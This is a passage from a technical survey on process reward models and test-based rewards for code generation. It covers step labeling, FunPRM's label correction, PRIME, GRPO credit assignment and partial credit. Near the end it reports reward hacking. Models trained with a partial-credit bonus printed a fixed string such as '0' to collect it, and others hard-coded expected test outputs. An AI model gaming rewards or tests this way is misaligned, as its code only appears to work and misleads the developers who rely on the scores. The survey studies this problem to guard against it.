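and the rewrite changes the middle line to `ordered = sorted(numbers)`. The program now fails on [5, 5, 3], so PRLCoder labels the line negative. Dai and colleagues' method would label the same prefix positive if any sampled completion removed the duplicates later. The PRM sees only the prefix, so it has to learn that this line is wrong without seeing the ending that made it wrong.

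Ye and colleagues also ran into weak tests. They used problems from MBPP, a set of simple Python tasks with three tests each, and some rewritten lines contained errors but still passed all three. So they had a language model write more tests before they produced about 6,100 training labels. On new examples, the PRM correctly classified 84% of the positive lines but only 65% of the negative ones.

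They used it to train PRLCoder, a small model of 770 million parameters, and tested the model on 100 MBPP problems. With 80 attempts per problem, PRLCoder solved 63.8%, compared with 60.3% before reinforcement learning and 62.2% for the best alternative. At the first attempt it solved 18.7%, up from 18.0%. A version trained with an ORM solved more at the first attempt (20.1%) but fewer with 80 attempts (57.9%). The line scores seem to have done more to preserve the variety of the model's solutions than to improve its first attempt.

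### Plans and whole drafts as steps

Many models reason in words before they write code. *CodePRM* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2025) scores the steps of this reasoning. It generates a tree of plans, writes programs at various points along the branches and runs them on private tests. Each planning step's score is the average share of tests passed by all the programs that descend from it.

A PRM trained in the usual way, with only the problem and the plan as input, did no better at choosing programs than random scores. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because a step in a programming plan, such as "use a priority queue", may be sound even if the code that follows is wrong, whereas a step in a mathematical solution often contains part of the calculation, so an error in the answer can be traced back to it. They therefore also gave the PRM the finished code and the messages from its test run,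 and this version chose better programs. The usual PRM was also trained on right-or-wrong labels instead of average pass rates, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the test messages.

The system writes a plan and a program, then runs the program on the public tests. If any test fails, the PRM scores each step of the plan, and the model rewrites weak steps, such as the one with the lowest score.

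CodePRM cannot score a partial program because it needs finished code and a test run before it can rate even the first step of the plan. It is useful for diagnosing a failed attempt and deciding what to rewrite, but it can't stop a model from continuing with a bad approach partway through a function.

Yu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Through Execution*, make every step a complete program, so nobody has to estimate the value of an unfinished one. In their method, ORPS, a model reasons about the task and writes a full draft. The system runs the draft and measures its correctness, speed and complexity. The same model then criticizes the draft in light of these results and scores it. ORPS combines this score with the measurements, keeps the best few drafts and asks the model to improve them or try a different algorithm.

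On LBPP, a benchmark of 162 competitive programming problems, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 40.1% with a single attempt and 53.1% with best-of-N selection. With ORPS, it solved 59.9% using tests it had written itself and 77.8% with access to the benchmark's own tests. The 14-billion-parameter version of the model solved 61.7% with both ORPS and best-of-N. On the simpler MBPP problems, best-of-N did better than ORPS with both models.

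Yu and colleagues also tried scoring individual lines of reasoning before there was any code to run. When the same model served as the critic, this method solved 38.3% of the LBPP problems. They then trained two PRMs to replace the critic, one on 13,644 labels from GPT-4o and one on 836 steps that three of the researchers had checked by hand.

| Scoring method | 20 model calls per problem | 100 model calls per problem |
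|---|---|---|
| PRM trained on GPT-4o labels | 44.4% | 35.8% |
| PRM trained on human-checked labels | 40.7% | 42.0% |
| ORPS | 48.4% | 64.2% |

With the first PRM, more searching made the results worse, much as it had with Cobbe and colleagues' verifier. Yu and colleagues conclude that code generation doesn't need separately trained PRMs. But neither PRM was trained on test results, so the experiment is not evidence against Monte Carlo labels. It is stronger evidence for running the code, since ORPS fell from 59.9% to 43.8% when the model wasn't given the execution results.

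Later work also searches through drafts. In *ReMCTS*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) arrange the drafts in a tree and record a diagnosis of each failure, so that the search can avoid repeating the failure in other branches. The method beat direct generation in 8 of 10 combinations of model and benchmark when a few visible tests guided the search. Its results were less consistent without tests.

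Functions, which Zhang and colleagues use as steps, lie between lines and whole drafts.

Programs that draw pictures are one kind of code that can be scored directly while still incomplete. *IR4RL* (2026) trains models to write programs that reproduce a target picture. Such a program can be run at any point, and whatever it has drawn stays on the page, so each new piece of code can be rewarded for bringing the drawing closer to the target. These rewards alone accounted for most of the improvement over rewarding only the finished picture. The final reward was still necessary because a program can improve the drawing at every step and stop long before the picture is complete.

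### Step scores for writing tests

The same methods can train models to write tests. Gan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment*, give a model a task and a faulty program. The model must find an input that makes the program fail and state the correct result. It does this in three stages: it analyzes the bug, designs the input, and predicts the result.

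Gan and colleagues label each step by the progress it makes. They estimate the chance of success before and after the step from eight completions, and count the step as good if the second estimate is at least 90% of the first. Sampling noise is a serious problem for this rule. One fewer success after the step is enough for a negative label, because even a drop from eight successes to seven gives a ratio of only 0.875. A harmless step that leaves the true chance at 0.5 would get a negative label about 40% of the time. To reduce the noise, they have another language model judge every step and keep only the solutions on which the two sets of labels fully agree.

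In reinforcement learning, they add the step scores only when the finished test succeeds on both counts. Dai and colleagues instead gave line scores ten times more weight when the program failed. Both were trying to limit reward hacking. Step scores can add the most information on failed attempts, since the final reward doesn't distinguish one failure from another. But the PRM is also more likely to encounter unfamiliar material in failed attempts and make mistakes that the model can exploit. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends using step rewards only to supplement sparse test rewards and keeping them aligned with the final test results.

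Gan and colleagues then compared different ways of using the same step scores with a 7-billion-parameter model on 437 tasks.

| Reward | Tests that expose the bug and state the correct result |
|---|---|
| Final result only | 25.17% |
| Plus the average step score, applied to the whole solution | 24.71% |
| Plus the lowest step score, applied to the whole solution | 26.77% |
| Plus a separate score for each step | 27.69% |

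Scoring each step separately worked best, though it beat using only the final result by 11 of the 437 tasks. It also did better with a smaller model and on two other benchmarks. Teaching the model to correct the stated result when it has already found a good input raised the success rate to 28.83%.

### Reusing mathematical step models

Good step labels for code take a lot of resources to produce, so it would help if PRMs trained on mathematics also worked for programs. In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one PRM on mathematics and another on code, both starting from the same 72-billion-parameter model. They then used each PRM to choose among eight programs written by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

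| Selection method | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 81.1% | 72.2% | 14.2% | 49.0% |
| Majority vote | 81.5% | 73.7% | 15.6% | 50.7% |
| PRM trained on mathematics | 86.0% | 77.3% | 22.6% | 54.2% |
| PRM trained on code | 84.2% | 78.6% | 18.7% | 52.3% |

The mathematics PRM did better than the code PRM in eight of twelve comparisons across three program-writing models and four benchmarks, did worse in two, and tied in two. Chen, Wang and colleagues suggest that PRMs pick up general patterns of good reasoning. For example, theirs gave higher scores to answers in which the model stopped to reconsider.

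The quality of the labels may also explain the result. The mathematics data included human labels from PRM800K, and the researchers used several models to filter out doubtful steps. For code, language models wrote and annotated the reasoning. The experiment therefore doesn't show how a mathematics PRM would compare with one trained on code labels from thorough tests.

### Learning step scores from final labels alone

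PRIME, which Cui and colleagues introduced in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025), needs neither step labels nor extra completions. It trains a language model $\pi_\phi$ on final labels only and compares it with a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The score of a whole solution $y$ is

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \sum_{i} \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_i \mid y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid y_{<i})}$$

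where $y_i$ is the $i$-th token, $y_{<i}$ is everything before it and $\beta$ is a constant. Training raises this score for correct solutions and lowers it for wrong ones, just as for an ORM. But a language model computes the probability of a text as a product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm splits into a sum with one term per token. Each term serves as that token's reward, and adding up the terms for a line or a function gives a score for that step.

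This produces step scores with almost no extra effort wherever there are final labels, and the model can keep learning from new verdicts during reinforcement learning. But a verdict constrains only the total credit, not how it is divided among the steps. The model must infer that division from many solutions that share some steps and differ in others.

Xie and colleagues tested a PRM of this kind, EurusPRM, on mathematics. Its first version had an average F1 score of 31.2 for finding errors, close to the 30.4 of their own model trained on raw Monte Carlo labels. On grade-school problems, however, it located more of the errors than their model did (46.9% compared with 33.2%) but recognized far fewer of the correct solutions (42.0% compared with 92.7%). It was better at choosing among eight solutions (74.2% compared with 71.5%), but it was trained on more than three times as many examples.

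## Using final test results to correct noisy step scores

PRIME derives its step scores from final verdicts alone, whereas Zhang and colleagues start with Monte Carlo labels and use the verdicts to correct them. They introduced this method in *DreamPRM-Code* in December 2025 and extended it in *FunPRM* a few weeks later. The method prompts the model to write a program as a series of functions, each of which counts as a step. During training, it adjusts the step labels to make the PRM better at judging finished programs.

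### Functions as steps

Zhang and colleagues object to scoring code line by line because a program can have hundreds of lines to score. They also object to scoring a plan written beforehand, because that ignores the reasoning in the code itself. They prompt the model to move repeated operations and self-contained calculations into separate functions, to avoid nesting one function inside another, and to put the main function first. Each function must begin with a docstring, a short description in ordinary language. The main function's docstring explains the algorithm and strategy, and each helper function's docstring explains the helper's logic and purpose.

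Written this way, the running example might look like this:

```python
def second_largest(numbers):
    """Sort the distinct numbers and return the next-to-last one."""
    return sort_distinct(numbers)[-2]

def sort_distinct(numbers):
    """Return the distinct numbers in ascending order."""
    return sorted(set(numbers))
```

This program has two steps. After the first, the PRM's input is only `second_largest`, which can't run yet because the helper is missing. But the docstring specifies what the helper has to do, so the PRM can assess the approach. If the model then ends the helper with `return sorted(numbers)`, the program is wrong, but the error is in the helper, not the main function.

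The number of steps depends on the model's style as well as the problem. Zhang and colleagues found that o4-mini generally wrote more functions for harder problems but solved some hard ones with a single function. A program with one function has no unfinished prefix, so the PRM scores only the complete program, as an ORM would.

The prompt also has a benefit that doesn't depend on the PRM. Three computer science researchers compared programs written in this style with ordinary ones on 100 problems that both versions solved and 100 that neither solved. They consistently preferred the version with functions. They found the correct programs more readable and the faulty ones easier to reuse or fix.

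### Adjusting the labels

Let $s_1, \ldots, s_n$ be prefixes that end after a complete function, and let $\hat{y}_i$ be the soft Monte Carlo label of $s_i$. Let $z_1, \ldots, z_m$ be finished programs, with $R_j = 1$ if $z_j$ passes its test suite and 0 if it fails. The PRM is $f_\phi$, where $\phi$ stands for its adjustable parameters. With squared error as the measure of loss, the ideal labels $y$ would solve

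$$\min_{y}\; \sum_{j} \left(f_{\phi^*(y)}(z_j) - R_j\right)^2 \quad\text{where}\quad \phi^*(y) = \arg\min_{\phi} \sum_i \left(f_\phi(s_i) - y_i\right)^2$$

The expression on the right trains a PRM on a given set of step labels. The one on the left looks for the labels whose PRM makes the smallest errors on finished programs. Solving this exactly would mean training a new PRM after every small change to the labels, so Zhang and colleagues replace the full training with a single gradient step:

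$$\hat{\phi} = \phi - \eta\, \nabla_\phi \sum_i \left(f_\phi(s_i) - y_i\right)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. They then measure the error of the updated PRM on the finished programs,

$$M = \sum_j \left(f_{\hat{\phi}}(z_j) - R_j\right)^2$$

and move each label slightly in the direction that reduces $M$. Training alternates between updating the PRM and updating the labels. In these equations the PRM never trains on finished programs directly, and the test verdicts affect it only by changing the step labels.

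In *DreamPRM-Code* the labels themselves are the adjustable numbers. *FunPRM* keeps the original labels and stores a correction $\theta_i$ for each one in a table:

$$y_i = \min\left(1,\, \max\left(0,\, \hat{y}_i + \theta_i\right)\right)$$

The minimum and maximum clamp the label to the range from 0 to 1, so it can represent a probability. A label of 0.25 with a correction of 0.1 becomes 0.35, while a label of 0.95 with the same correction becomes 1. When $\hat{y}_i + \theta_i$ falls outside this range, a small change in $\theta_i$ doesn't change the label, so the gradient with respect to $\theta_i$ is zero.

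Zhang and colleagues chose to store corrections in a table rather than predict them with a neural network, because coding datasets are small and a network could overfit them. But a correction learned for one prefix can't be applied to another, so anything shared between prefixes has to come from the PRM.

### Which way a label moves

The two equations above determine how the correction treats each label. The gradient step contains the term $2\eta\, y_i \nabla_\phi f_\phi(s_i)$, and no other term depends on $y_i$, so

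$$\frac{\partial \hat{\phi}}{\partial y_i} = 2\eta\, \nabla_\phi f_\phi(s_i)$$

The error on finished programs depends on the updated parameters as follows:

$$\nabla_{\hat{\phi}} M = 2 \sum_j \left(f_{\hat{\phi}}(z_j) - R_j\right) \nabla_{\hat{\phi}} f_{\hat{\phi}}(z_j)$$

By the chain rule, the inner product of these two vectors is the gradient for the label:

$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial y_i} = 4\eta \sum_j \left(f_{\hat{\phi}}(z_j) - R_j\right) \left\langle \nabla_\phi f_\phi(s_i),\, \nabla_{\hat{\phi}} f_{\hat{\phi}}(z_j) \right\rangle$$

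The factor $f_{\hat{\phi}}(z_j) - R_j$ is negative when the PRM scores a correct program too low and positive when it scores a wrong program too high. The inner product is large when the PRM treats the prefix and the program similarly, so that training the PRM to score the prefix higher also raises its score for the program. Labels move against the gradient, so a step's label rises when the PRM underrates correct programs that it treats as similar to that step, and falls when it overrates similar wrong ones.

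For example, suppose the prefix is the `second_largest` function above and there are two finished programs, one with the correct helper and one with the faulty helper. The PRM gives both programs 0.7. If both inner products are 1, the sum is $(0.7 - 1) + (0.7 - 0) = 0.4$. This is positive, so the label falls. If the label was 0.5 and half of all completions are correct, the label was already right and the correction makes it worse. The PRM overrates these programs on average, and the method can fix that only by changing the labels of similar prefixes.

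If the PRM had instead given both programs 0.5, the two terms would cancel and the label would not change. The correction can therefore reduce a general tendency to score too high or too low. It can also help the PRM tell right programs from wrong ones when some prefixes resemble the right ones more closely. But the formula contains no term for whether the prefix has an error or how often it can be completed.

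This derivation assumes plain gradient descent, but Zhang and colleagues use the Adam optimizer, which rescales each parameter's step. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive the corresponding formula for Adam in *JURIST*, a related method from the same group that adjusts how much each training example counts instead of changing its label. In their formula, the rescaling changes the weighting inside the inner product.

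Qin and colleagues also measured what affects such inner products. Their gradients came from a model that compares two finished programs, so the results may not carry over to step scores. All the training gradients shared a component, which would tend to move everything in the same direction. Examples also matched more closely when the same model had written the programs, and there was weaker evidence of the same effect when the problems came from the same contest site. A step's label could therefore change because of errors on programs that resemble it in style.

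Computing the exact gradient for a general loss involves mixed second derivatives with respect to the labels and the PRM's parameters, which is expensive. Zhang and colleagues avoid this with a finite difference, which estimates a derivative from two nearby values. Let $v = \nabla_{\hat{\phi}} M$, the direction in which the error on finished programs grows fastest, and let $\phi^+ = \phi + \alpha v$ and $\phi^- = \phi - \alpha v$ for a small $\alpha$. If $L_n$ is the loss on the prefixes, then

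$$\nabla_\theta M \approx -\eta\, \frac{\nabla_\theta L_n(\phi^+, \theta) - \nabla_\theta L_n(\phi^-, \theta)}{2\alpha}$$

For squared error and a label that isn't clamped, this simplifies to

$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial \theta_i} \approx \frac{\eta}{\alpha} \left(f_{\phi^+}(s_i) - f_{\phi^-}(s_i)\right)$$

In effect, the method creates two versions of the PRM, one slightly worse and one slightly better at judging finished programs, and compares the scores they give the step. If the worse version gives the higher score, the method lowers the step's label.

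Shortcuts like these keep the extra training time moderate. Training with one-step updates took Qin and colleagues 16 hours, compared with 13.3 hours for ordinary training. In image classification, *Efficient Bilevel Optimization for Meta Label Correction in Noisy Label Learning* (Nguyen and Ta, 2026) found that a faster approximation may let noise from the uncorrected labels leak into the main model.

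### A difference of one problem

The two versions share a test set and a basic procedure but differ in several details.

| | DreamPRM-Code | FunPRM |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the PRM | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
| Source of the score | An added scoring layer | Probability of answering "+" instead of "−" |
| Models that wrote the training programs | Qwen3-Coder-30B | o4-mini, Qwen3-Coder-30B and DeepSeek-Coder |
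| Candidates per test problem | 4 | 8 |

Both versions learned from 601 LiveCodeBench problems published before August 2024. The main test used 131 problems published after the start of February 2025, so no test problem could appear in the PRM's training data. OpenAI's o4-mini, at high reasoning effort, wrote the candidate solutions, and the system returned the one with the highest average step score. Qwen3-Coder-30B produced the completions for the Monte Carlo labels in both versions, so the original labels reflect what that model could finish rather than what o4-mini could.

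Zhang and colleagues report percentages, but the counts are easier to interpret:

| Method | Easy (31) | Medium (39) | Hard (61) | All (131) | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, one attempt | 31 | 35 | 35 | 101 | 77.1% |
| ORM | 31 | 35 | 38 | 104 | 79.4% |
| FunPRM without functions as steps | 31 | 35 | 39 | 105 | 80.1% |
| FunPRM without label correction | 31 | 36 | 38 | 105 | 80.2% |
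| FunPRM | 31 | 36 | 39 | 106 | 80.9% |

Label correction adds one solved hard problem here, and treating functions as steps adds one solved medium problem. Without those steps, FunPRM becomes an ORM that answers "+" or "−". This version is a closer comparison to the full FunPRM than the separate ORM in the table, which uses a scoring layer. The separate ORM's gap of two problems might therefore partly reflect its different design.

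A net difference of one problem can't be statistically significant. If two equally good methods disagree on $d$ problems, chance typically produces a difference of about $\sqrt{d}$, which is never less than one. Even the five-problem lead over o4-mini is uncertain. If FunPRM solved all 101 problems that o4-mini did and five more, chance alone would put all five disagreements on the same side about 6% of the time. The 77.1% baseline is also o4-mini's public leaderboard score, not the average of the candidates FunPRM chose from, so the new prompt may account for part of the difference.

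Neither paper gives error bars or results from repeated runs. *DreamPRM-Code* reports the same scores as *FunPRM* for the ORM, the uncorrected version and the full method at every difficulty level, even though it uses a smaller PRM and half as many candidates. Two experiments can produce identical counts when so few problems separate the methods, but it is safer to treat the two tables as one result than as a replication.

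Qin and colleagues report results that give some idea of the uncertainty. They also had o4-mini write candidates for the same 131 problems, but sampled only four per problem. Skywork-PRM, a publicly available PRM that Zhang and colleagues also tested, reached 74.1% with these candidates, compared with 78.1% in *FunPRM*. This gap of about five problems is as large as FunPRM's lead over o4-mini.

Qin and colleagues also ran their own judge with ten random seeds, so it wrote different reasoning each time. The standard deviation was between 0.8 and 1.7 points, depending on how they trained the judge. FunPRM's scores don't depend on sampled reasoning, so they should vary less in this respect, but they still depend on which candidates the generator produces and on randomness in training.

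JURIST is better evidence for the two-level idea than for corrected step labels, because its judge learns from test verdicts on finished programs and never scores a step. The method gives more weight to training examples that improve the judge's performance on a smaller set of newer or harder problems. With programs by DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale, this raised the average over ten seeds from 83.4% to 84.7%, a statistically significant gain. Adding the smaller set to the training data instead gave 82.8%. Zhang and colleagues could have made a similar comparison by training their PRM on finished programs and uncorrected prefixes together.

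The JURIST judge chose a correct solution from o4-mini's programs for 107 of 131 problems (81.7%), one more than FunPRM, although the two chose from different candidates.

### Other generators and BigCodeBench

Zhang and colleagues also tested FunPRM with four weaker generators on larger sets of problems. These were 454 LiveCodeBench problems published after the start of August 2024 and 340 from BigCodeBench, a benchmark of practical tasks that require functions from many software libraries. The table gives the share of problems solved.

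| Generator | Benchmark | No selection | ORM | Skywork-PRM | FunPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | LiveCodeBench | 33.1% | 35.4% | 33.9% | 36.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | LiveCodeBench | 27.5% | 28.4% | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | LiveCodeBench | 18.0% | 18.7% | 19.4% | 21.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | LiveCodeBench | 16.9% | 18.0% | 18.7% | 19.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | BigCodeBench | 46.3% | 46.8% | 45.9% | 47.9% |
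| GPT-4o-mini | BigCodeBench | 41.8% | 40.6% | 42.1% | 43.8% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | BigCodeBench | 40.9% | 40.6% | 40.7% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | BigCodeBench | 36.3% | 39.0% | 37.4% | 39.7% |

FunPRM did best in all eight rows. It also beat Self-Certainty, which picks the candidate the generator was most confident about and often did worse than no selection. This consistency is more persuasive than the o4-mini result, although the rows aren't independent because they reuse the same problems and PRM design. FunPRM also improved Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's results on harder-to-pass versions of HumanEval and MBPP without further training.

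The margins are still small, with FunPRM beating the next-best method on LiveCodeBench by two to nine problems out of 454. The ORM may also have been a weak baseline. With DeepSeek-Coder, its scores on medium and hard LiveCodeBench problems match the scores without selection to two decimal places, which suggests that it hardly distinguished between candidates. The results also lack error bars. For comparison, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a report on a language model, averages eight attempts per problem on a LiveCodeBench set of the same size and period.

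None of these larger tests includes a version without label correction, so they support only the combination of prompt, PRM and correction. The 131-problem test is the only evidence of what the correction itself adds.

Zhang and colleagues called 80.9% the state of the art on LiveCodeBench, comparing it with models on the public leaderboard at the time, where o4-mini led with 77.1%. Stronger generators already existed. On a larger set of the benchmark's problems, Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* (2026) lists o4-mini at 82.2% and Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, at 86.4%. By September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 led that leaderboard with 90.5%, and Vals AI no longer tests new models on the benchmark because scores have saturated.

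### Whether the corrected labels are truer

The idea behind the correction comes from research on mislabeled training data. *Meta Label Correction for Noisy Label Learning* (2019) starts from the intuition that a classifier trained on good corrected labels should make few errors on a separate set of clean examples. But inaccurate labels can also produce a classifier that does well on the clean set, so a low error rate doesn't guarantee that the labels are good.

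The inference is safer when the clean examples are of the same kind as the noisy ones. *Learning to Purify Noisy Labels via Meta Soft Label Corrector* (2020), which Zhang and colleagues cite as one of the first methods of this type, uses a small noise-free dataset to represent how clean labels are distributed. Zhang and colleagues have no clean labels for prefixes, so they use finished programs instead. Labels that improve judgments of finished programs may not improve judgments of prefixes, because judging a prefix requires predicting how a model will write the missing functions as well as finding errors in the existing code.

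Research on mathematics shows how far the two can diverge. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* compares PRMs trained from the same 7-billion-parameter model on different kinds of step label. Each PRM had to choose among eight solutions in one test and find the first faulty step in the other, ProcessBench.

| Source of step labels | Correct answer after choosing among 8 | F1 score on ProcessBench |
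|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Another language model | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Humans | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The PRMs rank in opposite orders on finding errors and choosing solutions. The differences in choosing solutions are small, but the PRM trained on human labels was far better at finding errors and no better at choosing solutions. This is partly because a test that scores only the final answer gives a PRM no credit for marking down a right answer reached by faulty reasoning.

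The same work found that several public PRMs, including the 7-billion-parameter Skywork-PRM, gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions. The final step usually contains the answer, so these PRMs were largely scoring outcomes. FunPRM's correction could encourage the same tendency, because it adjusts step labels only to improve the scoring of finished programs. Ranking candidates by the last score alone would be one way to check, since in FunPRM the last prefix is the whole program. If that worked as well as averaging all the scores, the scores for earlier functions would add little. For PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels in mathematics, the last score worked better than the product or the minimum of all the step scores.

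The correction also depends on the test suite. If a suite passes programs with a common mistake, $R_j$ is 1 for all of them, and the method raises the labels of steps that the PRM treats as similar. Some error in the verdicts may be tolerable, since *Set a Thief to Catch a Thief* (2025) corrects labels using a noisy validation set and gives a theoretical argument that such a set can replace a clean one. But the Monte Carlo labels normally come from the same tests as the final verdicts, so a mistake that the tests miss would inflate both and leave no disagreement for the correction to detect.

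Checking the step labels themselves would provide direct evidence. People could mark which prefixes in a sample contain an error, without seeing the labels, and then compare their judgments with the labels before and after correction. Related projects have made similar checks. Gan and colleagues tested their PRM for bug-finding tests on a separate set of human-verified steps, and it classified 77.1% correctly. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), which labels the steps of data-analysis agents, compared its labels with human judgments in 100 spot checks and found 86% agreement. Neither project uses final verdicts to correct labels, so these figures don't indicate how FunPRM would do.

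Since the step scores in *FunPRM* are meant to be likelihoods of success, researchers could also check them automatically. They could take a few hundred prefixes, sample 100 new completions for each from the model that produced the original labels, and run the tests. They could then see whether the corrected labels are closer than the original labels to the new success rates. People would still have to judge whether a low score reflects an error in the code or only that model's difficulty in finishing it.

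Other groups would need access to suitable models to test the scores. *Keep the Lineages Alive* (2026) looked for step-level reward models for code and found two. Neither had all three of released weights, a declared license and evidence that its step scores work for completing functions.

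## The case for rewarding only the final test result

Zhang and colleagues use final verdicts to repair step scores. If the verdicts are reliable enough for that, a developer could train the model on them directly, without building a separate model to score steps. This approach is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Its best-known success is *DeepSeek-R1*, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in January 2025.

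### DeepSeek's reasons for dropping step models

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a language model that had learned only to predict text, without giving it human-written solutions to imitate. The model earned a reward for a program that passed a set of test cases or a mathematical answer that matched the stored one. It earned a second reward for putting its reasoning between the required tags, and neither reward depended on what the reasoning said.

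During training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its solutions grew longer, and it increasingly went back over earlier steps and tried other approaches, although training did not directly reward this. On LiveCodeBench it solved 50.0% of the problems, compared with 36.2% for DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model built on the same base. The full DeepSeek-R1, which had several further stages of training, reached 65.9%.

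DeepSeek had also tried PRMs. It had trouble defining a small step in general reasoning, and more trouble deciding whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels are too expensive at scale. It also considers reward hacking inevitable once a PRM supplies the reward. Retraining the PRM to keep up takes more computing time and complicates the process. Reward hacking and the need for retraining are also why DeepSeek used no learned ORM for reasoning tasks.

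Some of these objections are weaker for code. Functions are a fairly natural unit, and sampled completions can label them without human help, though noisily. The worry about reward hacking has more support, since Dai and colleagues' model also began to exploit its line rewards. However, *DeepSeek-R1* gives no figures for the PRM experiments, so readers can't tell how good the step labels were or how much they helped. DeepSeek cautions that its failures don't rule the approach out. It accepts that PRMs are good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search, and objects mainly that they added too little to large-scale reinforcement learning to justify the extra computation.

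### How a group of programs divides the credit

DeepSeek's training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with other attempts at the same problem. The model writes $G$ programs, and program $i$ gets a reward $r_i$ from the tests. Its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. Training makes programs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, within limits on how far one update can go.

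Suppose 2 of 8 programs pass, and the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75}$, or 0.433. Each passing program gets $0.75/0.433 = 1.73$, and each failing one gets $-0.25/0.433 = -0.58$. Other results give these advantages:

| Programs that pass, out of 8 | Advantage of each passing program | Advantage of each failing program |
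|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

Every token in a program gets the same advantage, even though a passing program may contain a useless line and a failing one may go wrong only at the end. Comparing programs within the group corrects much of the resulting error in credit. Suppose four of the eight attempts at `second_largest` begin by sorting the list, and two of those pass. The other four begin by deleting one copy of the largest number, and all fail. Leaving aside the limits on updates and any adjustment for length, the sorting line gets a total of $2 \times 1.73 - 2 \times 0.58$, or about +2.3, and the deleting line gets $-4 \times 0.58$, or about −2.3.

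Training makes the sorting line more likely because half the programs that contain it pass, compared with a quarter of the whole group. A Monte Carlo label would measure the same success rate, but here the completions are programs the model had to write anyway. If all eight programs had begun by sorting, the increases and decreases in that line's probability would have canceled out, and training would have changed only the lines that differed. A model can therefore learn which steps to prefer from final test results, without anyone scoring individual steps. However, long programs seldom share more than a few opening words, so the model has to generalize across lines that are similar but not identical, which may take many attempts.

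When every program in a group fails, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that group. This is the main argument for denser feedback. If each program has a chance $p$ of success, all programs in a group of size $G$ fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. With a 1% chance of success and groups of 16, the size DeepSeek used, that happens 85% of the time.

Learning can still start from a very low success rate. In *Agnostics*, Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) trained small models to program in less common languages. At first, only 0.09% of Qwen3 4B's attempts at contest problems in Fortran succeeded. If every problem were equally hard, about 97% of its groups of 32 attempts would have contained no success. The reward stayed at zero for the first several updates, but the trained model solved 15% of a Fortran version of LiveCodeBench, up from 0%. It had some help from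 the training prompt, which included advice about Fortran that another model had written after reading a batch of faulty programs.

Two smaller models, with 1.7 billion and 3 billion parameters, didn't improve on the same problems, which may have been too hard for them. DeepSeek also got no meaningful gains on AIME in early experiments with models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters.

### Partial credit

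Rewarding partial success is a simple way to get a signal from failed programs. *Automatic Unit Test Data Generation and Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Code Synthesis* (Gorinski, Zimmer and colleagues, 2023) bases the reward on the share of tests that a program passes, raised to a power that can make the first passed test add the most to the reward. A program that doesn't compile gets a reward of −10.

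Some tasks make partial credit too easy to earn. One problem in *Agnostics* is to decide whether a number is non-prime. It has a test for 2, which is prime, and one for 10, which isn't, so a program that always prints "True" passes half the tests.

Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues tried an even looser rule, which gave 0.2 to any program that ran without an error but printed the wrong result. A program that passed every test still got 1. They trained two models this way to write Lua:

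| Reward | LiveCodeBench in Lua | Held-out Codeforces problems in Lua |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail only | 23.0% | 24.8% |
| With partial credit, first run | 18.6% | 13.3% |
| With partial credit, second run | 20.2% | 15.6% |

The LiveCodeBench difference could be partly chance, since two other pass-or-fail runs with the same group size and temperature scored 19.9% and 21.6%. The drop on the Codeforces problems is much larger. The models had learned to collect the 0.2, often by announcing a "draft" answer and submitting a program that ignored the problem and printed a fixed string such as "0". When the researchers instead rewarded programs for passing only the public tests, the models tended to write the expected results directly into the code.

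With GRPO, such a bonus has a larger effect than its size suggests. If all eight programs in a group fail but four of them run, the rewards are four of 0.2 and four of 0. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.1, so the programs that run get an advantage of +1, the same as a correct program gets when half the group passes. Cutting the bonus to 0.02 would leave these advantages unchanged, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. On hard problems, where correct programs are rare, the bonus is often the only thing the model can learn from.

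Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, report better results from a reward with more stages. A program scores 0.2 for valid syntax, 0.4 if it also runs without an error, and 0.6 if it also prints anything. The remaining 0.4 depends on the share of tests passed. They chose these stages because about a quarter of the failures they had examined were programs that printed nothing, often because the code computed a result but did not print it. A pass-or-fail reward gives these programs the same score as programs with syntax errors.

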